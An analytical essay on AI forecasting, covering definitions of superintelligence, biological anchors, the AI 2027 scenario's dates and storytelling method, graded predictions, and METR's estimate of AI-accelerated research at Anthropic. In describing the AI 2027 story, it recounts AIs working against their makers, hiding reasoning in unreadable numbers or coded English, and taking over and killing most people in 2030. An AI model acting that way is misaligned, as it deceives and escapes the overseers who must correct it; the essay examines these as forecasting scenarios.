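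Nobody has data that could determine the number of jumps. The method treats research skill as a stand-in for general skill, although current AIs are much better at some kinds of work than at others. An SAR could help a company train AIs for other jobs, but the company would still need examples of good work in those jobs or some way for the AIs to practice them. The blogger thezvi expects a company to get from an SAR to a TED-AI or superintelligence quickly, because it would use the SAR to build better AIs.

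Another definition of superintelligence does not use the bell curve. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) describes an essay in which Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind defines it as AI that consistently outperforms large groups of experts at tasks that take people years. Researchers could test this by comparing an AI with a real laboratory or company, if they first agreed on the size of the group. Genewein thinks that running more copies of a human-level AI at higher speed might be enough for some forms of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's definition requires higher-quality work, so a million copies of an expert would not meet it however much they produced.

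### Two older rulers

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Its milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution, and its median date was 2050.

The simplest of the report's anchors was a human childhood and early adulthood. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to mature:

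10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Another anchor was all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates between these extremes. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the lifetime anchor. GPT-4 was not transformative, so the lifetime anchor was too low, at least for the methods of 2023.

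The report's other inputs now look too slow. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two or three years. *Что будет после AGI* puts the improvement over the past decade at three to six times a year. After six years, halving every two and a half years makes training about 5 times as efficient, while tripling every year makes it 729 times as efficient. Researcher Tom Davidson's later model used the same brain-based requirement and gave 2040 for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, updating that model for faster progress in chips and algorithms gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Cotra's brain-based requirement has therefore held up better than the forecast date, though nobody can say how well until transformative AI exists.

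In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. Effective compute had grown roughly 100,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected about as much growth again by the end of 2027, and inferred another jump in capability as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would then do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, as a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could hire like a new colleague.

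Aschenbrenner's date looks good so far, since the AI 2027 forecasters now also consider an SAR likely in 2027. His scale of school ages has done worse, because AIs do not acquire abilities in the fairly regular order in which children acquire most of theirs. AI systems can reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which almost no adult could match, but still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The scale also has no level above the adult expert, so it cannot define an SIAR or an ASI.

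### How the dates depend on one another

The forecast date for superintelligence is calculated from the date for AC, so any error in the AC date carries over. The AI Futures Project reported that when Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their AC medians forward by about a year and a half in April 2026, their TED-AI medians moved by a similar amount.

Forecasting each later milestone adds an assumption about how much AI speeds up research. AI 2027 estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then shortened that time according to the expected speedup. Suppose AC arrives in January 2029, and people alone would need 5 years to get from there to SAR and another 50 to get to ASI. If AI makes research 5 times as fast during the first gap and 50 times as fast during the second, each takes one year and ASI arrives in January 2031. If both speedups are half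 as large, ASI arrives in 2033. If AC also arrives two years later, ASI arrives in 2035.

These errors can also reinforce one another. In the AI Futures Model, assumptions that make automated coding arrive earlier also tend to speed up the later steps. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have an acceleration in taste stronger than AI 2027's, about twice the share among all simulations. So a forecaster who is too optimistic about coding will probably be too optimistic about the later steps. Kokotajlo doubts that the link is so simple, because if AC takes longer, companies will have more computing power when it arrives, which could make the later steps extremely fast.

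### Whether chips, data and the physical world set the pace

The main objection to short gaps between milestones is that research requires experiments as well as ideas. An AI company has a limited number of chips for running experiments, so even a thousand brilliant AIs may spend most of their time waiting for chips.

*AI 2027* responded to the claim that AI progress must stop without more chips by arguing that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that better algorithms had supplied about half of AI's progress since 2020. If algorithmic progress became 10 times as fast and computing power stopped growing, overall progress would still be 5 times as fast. This answers the claim, but it does not show that algorithms can improve 10 times as fast when finding better ones also takes experiments.

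The AI Futures Model now includes computing power for experiments, which the 2025 timelines model omitted. The change moved the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder back by about a year. Its effect on later milestones is less certain, because nobody knows how much a shortage of chips would slow research. The forecasters' 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labor ran from 2 to 201 times the normal pace. Within that range, automating coding could make little difference or could shorten a year of research to less than two days.

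The model treats data more simply, assuming that it improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks a shortage of data would probably delay AC somewhat, especially where AI-generated data is a poor substitute, and he uses his judgment to allow for this. Data could be a greater obstacle for TED-AI, which has to master work that AI companies do not do themselves.

The model also leaves out AIs that design better chips, automate chip production or speed up the wider economy. The forecasters think this omission makes the model predict progress that is too slow, since such work would eventually supply more computing power. But chip factories take years to build, so new ones could do little to relieve a shortage of computing power in the first months after AC. In August 2026 the group also began to account for the time needed to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better algorithms,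 and this lowered their estimate of the chance of very fast progress. Brendan Halstead added a 25% chance that unknown delays of this kind would make the time from AC to TED-AI at least six months.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The forecasters expect these steps to be faster than their own model suggests. In December 2025 Lifland estimated the time from AC to ASI as follows:

| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall view |
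|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | about 5 years | about 2 years |

Kokotajlo's overall median was about 1.5 years. Lifland shortened the model's result mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design and production, and because companies with vast amounts of AI labor could choose research that needs fewer experiments. Both reasons are plausible but rest on judgment, and they account for more than half of the five years. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less for this period than for the arrival of AC, and that he expected little new evidence about it during 2026.

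Some did arrive in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If half of progress comes from computing power and that half has not sped up, software progress must be about 2.4 times as fast. METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones notes, so the figure may not apply to research that is hard to score. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said, "AI is speeding up our research, but it’s hard to say exactly how much."

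## Turning dated milestones into a scenario

Lifland's forecast for superintelligence is spread over decades, but a story has to put the event in one month. AI 2027 gives every milestone a date and fills the months between milestones with company decisions, espionage and politics. The story drew far more attention than the team expected, and many readers treated its dates as the forecast.

### The dates in the story

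*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds models named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. In the table, "speed" is how fast OpenBrain's algorithms improve, as a multiple of how fast its staff could improve them without AI.

| Date in the story | Event | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 for its own research | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
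| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder (SC) | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people | 50 |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | – |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | – |

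The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, company leaders and officials continue despite signs that Agent-4 is working against them. AIs spend 2028 and 2029 building robots and factories, and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and people stay in control.

When the story came out, Jurkovic's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, roughly one and three years later than in the story. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031, while in the story AI has passed that level by the end of 2027.

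The scenario starts early, but its pace after March 2027 is closer to what the team expected. During that year AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every person at every task. The team called this pace roughly its median guess, but thought the process could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

The team put much less thought into other dates, including 2030, than into 2027. When Filan asked why the AIs wait two years after becoming superintelligent before they take over, Lifland told AXRP that the team had not thought much about the exact timing. In the story, the AIs risk little by waiting and want to be sure they can survive without people. The story presents both 2027 and 2030 with the same confidence.

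### Why the story is set in 2027

The team began the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. The story was due out two months later, and moving its events by a year would have taken a lot of work. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the team kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI and because it "would be annoying to change".

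The first reason is reasonable, because a story can use only one year and the mode is the year most likely to be exactly right. In the invented forecast with a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030, a story set in 2027 has a 16% chance of naming the correct year, compared with 6% for one set in 2030. But the median is the better guide to when the event will happen, because it gives the smallest average error in years.

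Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. Few readers could have mistaken the story for a middle estimate if this phrase had appeared beneath the title.

The original front page was less clear. Its first footnote, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, described the scenario as "something like our mode" and the team's median dates for AGI as "somewhat longer". Lifland's median was about four years later. A box in the scenario was headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027". The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that Kokotajlo, in an interview at the launch, predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". In November 2025 the team added a note to the front page saying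 that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were later.

### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo had used the same form in *What 2026 looks like*, published in 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had all happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. For instance, the chip shortage in his story eases in 2024 because manufacturers have had time to build factories, and a new shortage begins in 2026 because AI products have become so popular.

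The procedure follows a rule of probability. The chance of a whole history is the chance of its first year, multiplied by the chance of the second year given the first, and so on:

P(2022 to 2026) = P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × … × P(2026 | 2022 to 2025)

Kokotajlo worked forward mainly because most authors choose an ending first and then arrange events to reach it or to support an argument, and real events don't unfold that way. He also expected to learn from the attempt, because trying to write a possibility down can make it seem more or less plausible.

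The method forced him to invent a lot. At several points he thought what he had written was implausible but couldn't think of anything better. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly, and challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had been more accurate. That is a fair standard for comparing forecasters, but a story could meet it and still predict the future poorly if all the others were worse.

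A story written forward can also diverge from its author's own forecast. In an unfinished draft of the next chapter, Kokotajlo had AI take over in 2027, although his median for AGI at the time was about 2029. Each year had seemed plausible given the one before, but the whole sequence moved faster than he expected.

The AI 2027 team also wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. It says it had no particular ending in mind. But the team had less freedom over the year of AGI, because its lead author's median forecast was 2027 when it started and the date was hard to change later.

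Choosing the likeliest event at every step creates another problem, which Lifland described to AXRP. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of bringing something extraordinary. In any given month the likeliest outcome is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a story built this way never includes such an event. Over three years, however, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%

A realistic story should therefore contain some unlikely events, even though the author will probably choose the wrong ones. Lifland thinks AI 2027 may have had too few. The team was wary of adding more because critics could call any one of them absurd.

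### What the detail is for

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project argues that writing a concrete scenario reveals gaps that are easy to miss in an abstract argument. In a later scenario of their own, the group's writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before anyone built a superhuman coder. They then realized that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist, so they had to go back and add a crash program to develop it. Someone who only recommended "an international pause" might never have noticed the problem.

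The team learned something similar from writing the slowdown ending. They first tried to give people much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but could not find a believable way for the competing countries to allow that much time. In the published ending, humanity therefore depends partly on luck. This is useful evidence of how the team sees international politics, but weaker evidence about international politics itself, since other writers might have found a way.

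Detail also produces claims that people can check. Anyone can compare a real company's revenue with the $35 billion that OpenBrain earns in 2026, and the team hoped that firm predictions would let people see years later who had been right. The team also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but few of the entries were as good as Lifland had hoped.

### How added detail makes a story less likely

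Each detail a writer adds to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true, but often makes it seem more likely to readers. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) demonstrated this with two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The combined event cannot be more likely, since relations break off in every future where both things happen, but the second group's average estimate was about three times as high. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

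AI 2027 has many such links. Take five: a superhuman coder arrives by March 2027, China steals the model behind it, superintelligence follows within a year, the AI's goals differ from its makers', and the people in charge decide to keep racing. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

Human extinction, the story's best-known event, is a further step. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, and many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Assuming 50% lowers the figure to about 8%.

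One reply is that the steps are not independent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each of the five steps has a 90% chance, and a 40% chance that it is slow, in which case each has a 40% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now

0.6 × 0.9⁵ + 0.4 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 36%

That is twice the earlier figure. But the reply works only if 70% is the chance of each step considered on its own. If 70% is the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, as in Kokotajlo's method, the correlations are already included and 17% is correct.

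The team can also reply that the story stands for a family of similar paths. In the story, Agent-3 reasons in streams of numbers that people cannot read. The team explains in a box that AIs might instead think in an artificial language or learn to hide messages in ordinary English, with much the same consequences. If each of these three routes has a 20% chance and no two can happen together, there is a 60% chance that people cannot follow the AIs' reasoning, though only a 20% chance that it happens as in the story. Lifland similarly put the chance that AIs develop the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

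This is a good answer to a critic who dismisses the story because one detail is improbable. It also makes the story harder to test, since the team did not fully specify which scenarios belong to the family. The box on Agent-3's reasoning does set one limit, saying that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if AIs still reason mostly in honest English when they automate AI research. There is no similar limit for the date. If a superhuman coder arrived in 2030 and superintelligence in 2033, readers would disagree about whether the story was basically right.

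The AI Futures Project acknowledges most of these dangers. It warns that writers may become more confident merely by being specific, and that people judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them. It also says that writers cannot show in a story which parts they are sure of, because a sentence like "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" is awkward. It used boxes, footnotes and research supplements to supply what the story left out.

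### Whether the modeling supports the story

AI 2027 came with five supplements and code for running simulations, which led to another objection. The physicist titotal, who criticized the timelines model, suspected that the story spread so widely because it combined vivid fiction with research that looked rigorous. In titotal's view, the model was too weak to justify the trust readers placed in the story.

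Lifland's account of how the team worked supports part of this complaint. The team put its computing power estimates almost directly into the story and took the goals of the story's AIs from a study of possible AI goals. The takeoff forecast influenced how the milestones were spaced. But the timelines forecast came late and mainly explained views the team already held, so the date of March 2027 did not come from a simulation.

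Because the date rested mostly on the team's judgment, titotal's other criticisms of the simulation weaken it less than they would if the simulation had produced it. The date deserves as much weight as readers give that judgment. Lifland accepted some of the technical criticisms but disagreed with titotal about the value of such exercises.

The research also supports the early chapters much better than the later ones. For 2025 and 2026 the team relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It warned that its uncertainty rises substantially after that, when AI begins to speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project's role-playing exercise based on the story begins in April 2027 because that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The parts that readers remember, the espionage charge, the vote and the takeover, all depend on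 what happens around or after that point. A reader impressed by the charts for 2026 could easily place the same trust in events in 2030, which the charts do not cover.

### Several futures instead of one

A writer can describe several possible paths instead of committing to one. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five core scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete.

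The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors that could affect important decisions about AI, then cut them to nine by removing those that were mainly causes or consequences of others. The nine include whether AI can make AI research as a whole at least three times as fast, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict AI development.

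The team then treated each of the nine factors as either happening or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, which alone removes 128 combinations. It sorted the rest into about ten types.

This process makes it harder to overlook a possibility, and a government can test a policy against every scenario. The AI Futures Project itself thinks becoming too attached to one scenario may be the biggest risk of writing one, and recommends policies that would work in many plausible futures. But readers can't infer how likely a kind of future is from the number of scenarios that describe it. For example, the Centre left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models cause no large-scale harm. It thought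 futures with such harm mattered more for policy, though it did not consider the omitted ones unlikely.

The Centre for Future Generations gives its scenarios year-by-year storylines but doesn't predict that any of them will happen. The British government's science office, GO-Science, takes a similar approach in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which combines six uncertainties into five stories. GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of each, in which case no outcome could show that the set was wrong.

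Without a predicted date, a reader also can't tell how urgent the problem is. A government that needs five years to build a system for checking compliance with a treaty should start now if a superhuman coder is likely in 2030, but can wait if 2050 is more likely. Dates expose mistakes in sequence, such as a pause that begins before anyone can verify it. A set of scenarios could keep most of these advantages if its writers gave each one a probability and a range of dates. Readers could then plan for several futures and later check whether the writers had judged the probabilities and dates well.

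### The postponed doomsday

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates. In January the press reported this as a delay to the end of the world. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described Kokotajlo as having "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Daily Mirror offered in its headline to reveal "exactly how long is left".

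The worst errors were in the Inc. magazine article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the AI 2027 scenario, that is the month when OpenBrain's safety team tries to make Agent-3 follow its rules. Superintelligence arrives eight months later, and people die in 2030 in only one of the two endings.

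Several articles gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Independent reported that date and a delay of about three years in the same sentence, although the scenario had put superintelligence in late 2027, seven years before 2034. Inc attributed the 2034 forecast to Kokotajlo, but it apparently came from the group's website, which at the time showed the new model's results with Lifland's inputs.

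In its correction, the group objected that the articles had mixed up the two forecasters and had compared an old most likely year with newer medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first and wrote to each publication. According to a comment on GreaterWrong's copy of the correction, only one replied, and it denied any mistake in its article.

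The journalists had less excuse than readers in April 2025, because the note about the most likely year had been on the front page for more than a month. But Lifland accepts that the title helped draw attention to one year. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, also has a year in its title, but that year is part of a recommendation. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

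## How the milestone forecasts have fared and been revised

Nobody can yet say whether AI 2027 chose the right date for a superhuman coder, but people can check its predictions about earlier events, such as test scores and company revenues, in the meantime. If these predictions keep failing, the forecaster has probably misjudged the path to the milestone. Successful predictions are weaker evidence that the date is right, because a forecaster can predict test scores perfectly and still be wrong about what score the milestone requires.

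### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade the scenario's numerical predictions with a pace multiplier. A value of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as in the story. OpenAI's valuation gives a simple example. Investors valued the company at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June, after two months. OpenAI's was there in October, after six:

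2 / 6 ≈ 0.33

The same arithmetic can convert a multiplier into a date. In the story, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication and reaches superintelligence later in 2027. At 65% of that pace, AI would take over coding after 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, in late 2027, and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly from then on, so they moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

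Their grades of February 2026 varied widely from one quantity to another:

| Quantity | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | the central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace |
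| Largest training run | continued growth | probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's |

The SWE-bench prediction was far too high. The best score started at 72% and rose by only 2.5 points instead of the expected 13. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 also overestimated progress on the benchmark, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

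The forecasting error that matters most for the milestone is in how much AI speeds up research on AI software. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of this speedup for early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was only about what they had originally assumed for the beginning. By their scoring, the speedup had reached 17% of what the story predicted. The overall grade of 65% therefore depends heavily on test scores and data centers, which are less directly related to automated coding.

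The grade also depends on the baseline and the averaging method. Measured by time horizon, AI progress kept up with the April 2025 model but was only 0.66 times as fast as the scenario website's curve, which contained a mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% when they averaged within each category of prediction and then across categories. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

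If nine predictions about hardware were exactly on pace, with a score of 1, and one about research speed scored 0.2, the average of all ten would be 0.92, but the average of the two categories would be 0.6. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the average over individual predictions a worse indicator. The choice of method also affects the forecast date. Before any adjustment for slower growth, a pace of 84% would put the start of the takeover of coding in May 2027, and a pace of 58% in April 2028.

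By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. It had new data, but it had also dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and its computing predictions for late 2025. Part of the rise may therefore come from the change in which predictions were counted.

The largest error in August was about how prominent AI would become in the public mind, at least by the survey the group chose as its measure. In the story's mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes them a national priority, but the group saw no sign of that. The early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was much more accurate. The story had Chinese models trailing by about six months, and one measurement put the real gap at about four.

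### Grades from outside

The forecasters assigned all these grades themselves. They chose which predictions to count and how to weight them, and for research speed they also estimated the outcome. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review by an outsider, found that everything the story had predicted for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which it calls roughly one month behind. A one-month delay over six months is a pace of about 83%, which broadly agrees with the more generous of the group's averages. The review acknowledges that these early predictions were the easiest to check.

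Naam grades AI 2027 much lower on real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of research task that AI could finish with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the scenario implied, and the gap was widening. This evidence covers only four months at one company, and the scenario's curve described METR's tests, not real work. But a superhuman coder has to do real work, so a forecast that fits only the tests could still be wrong by years about when the milestone will arrive.

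Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 looks like*, can now be checked against five years of events. According to the AI 2027 website, it predicted training runs that cost $100 million, US controls on chip exports, and models that reason by writing out their steps, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Its forecast that AI would match human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 was too slow, as Meta's program Cicero was already outscoring most of its human opponents in 2022.

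"What 2026 Looks Like", a story written in 2021, was too pessimistic about propaganda, which it expected to help split the internet into hostile political territories. An AI 2027 co-author has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than people feared. The story's successful predictions are impressive for 2021, but they are listed on a website that belongs to the author's own group. The story also gave few numbers, so readers grading it have to decide what counts as a success.

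### How the dates moved

While revising its dates, the group has changed its headline milestone twice, from a superhuman coder to an automated coder (AC) and then to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). It has also forecast AI that matches top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI). The table gives medians for the two forecasters with the longest record.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What mainly moved it |
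|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| December 2025 | TED-AI | end of 2030 | start of 2035 | Modeling |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Data and judgment |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | Modeling |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | Data |

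In December 2025 the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. The main reason was that AI speeds up research less in the new model in the years before coding is fully automated. News about AI accounted for little of the change.

The April 2026 revision combined data, mainly METR's new results, with judgment, such as Kokotajlo's lower threshold for an automated coder. The AI Futures Project also noted that nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. It gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI research would be automated even sooner.

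The August revision came mainly from new ways of anchoring the model in coding uplift and revenue, and the group described its timelines as only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because events were moving at about 75% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. Lifland set his date later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and he chose 2030. In August he thought the later date looked more accurate. Less than three months later, he expected SAR, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

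### What METR found at Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, on the Anthropic report behind the November revision. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, training and the use of AI.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

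The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

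*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread of comments, offers a rival explanation. Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced these models, while Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. The pace at the frontier as a whole has not doubled twice, as it might have if AI-assisted research had added to the earlier gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account, since in April it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

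The public chart can also be read as showing a smaller contribution from AI. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the points fit a one-time jump with the arrival of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no lasting acceleration, but it does not rule out a jump followed by faster growth.

According to METR, the estimate could be too high because AECI favors tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. It could also be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

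### How much of the evidence is public

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. Outsiders cannot confirm this, and METR says that readers must rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

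Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it means almost nobody can examine the evidence behind the forecast.

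METR took no payment for the work, but it relied on Anthropic for access, which Mother Jones notes is still at the company's discretion. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic plans to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, which could make later estimates better informed without making METR more independent.

The report also showed how hard it is to tell when a company has crossed a threshold it defined in advance. In Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that the speedup was less than 2. Its private report gave a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's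 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models from July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might very soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's public report that it already had. The two statements disagree less than they seem to, because the measurement error is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

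### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

One way to reach the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI is to take 80% of METR's doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The same formula converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's contribution. The estimate that includes all developers is 1.4, which the formula converts to only 1.3.

The group calculates that an acceleration of 1.7 is five months ahead of AI 2027. In February it had rated AI's contribution to research as one of the scenario's least accurate predictions. Either that contribution grew extremely fast in nine months, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

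The size of the acceleration surprised the forecasters. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. thezvi reports that METR's team had also not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

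The group then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
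| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only singularity | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The pairs of dates reflect different assumptions. The date for research taste depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The date for the index is July assuming that automation contributed nothing meaningful a year ago, and December assuming that employees' reports are accurate.

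Most of the simple methods don't account for any further speedup as AI takes over more of the research, so their dates may be too late. But employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the dates too early. The agreement between the methods is less impressive than the table suggests, because nearly all of them depend on data from one company. If Anthropic was catching up with a technique that OpenAI already had, several of these trends could flatten at the same time.

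The February date deserves particular caution. To get it, the forecasters ran their existing model and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

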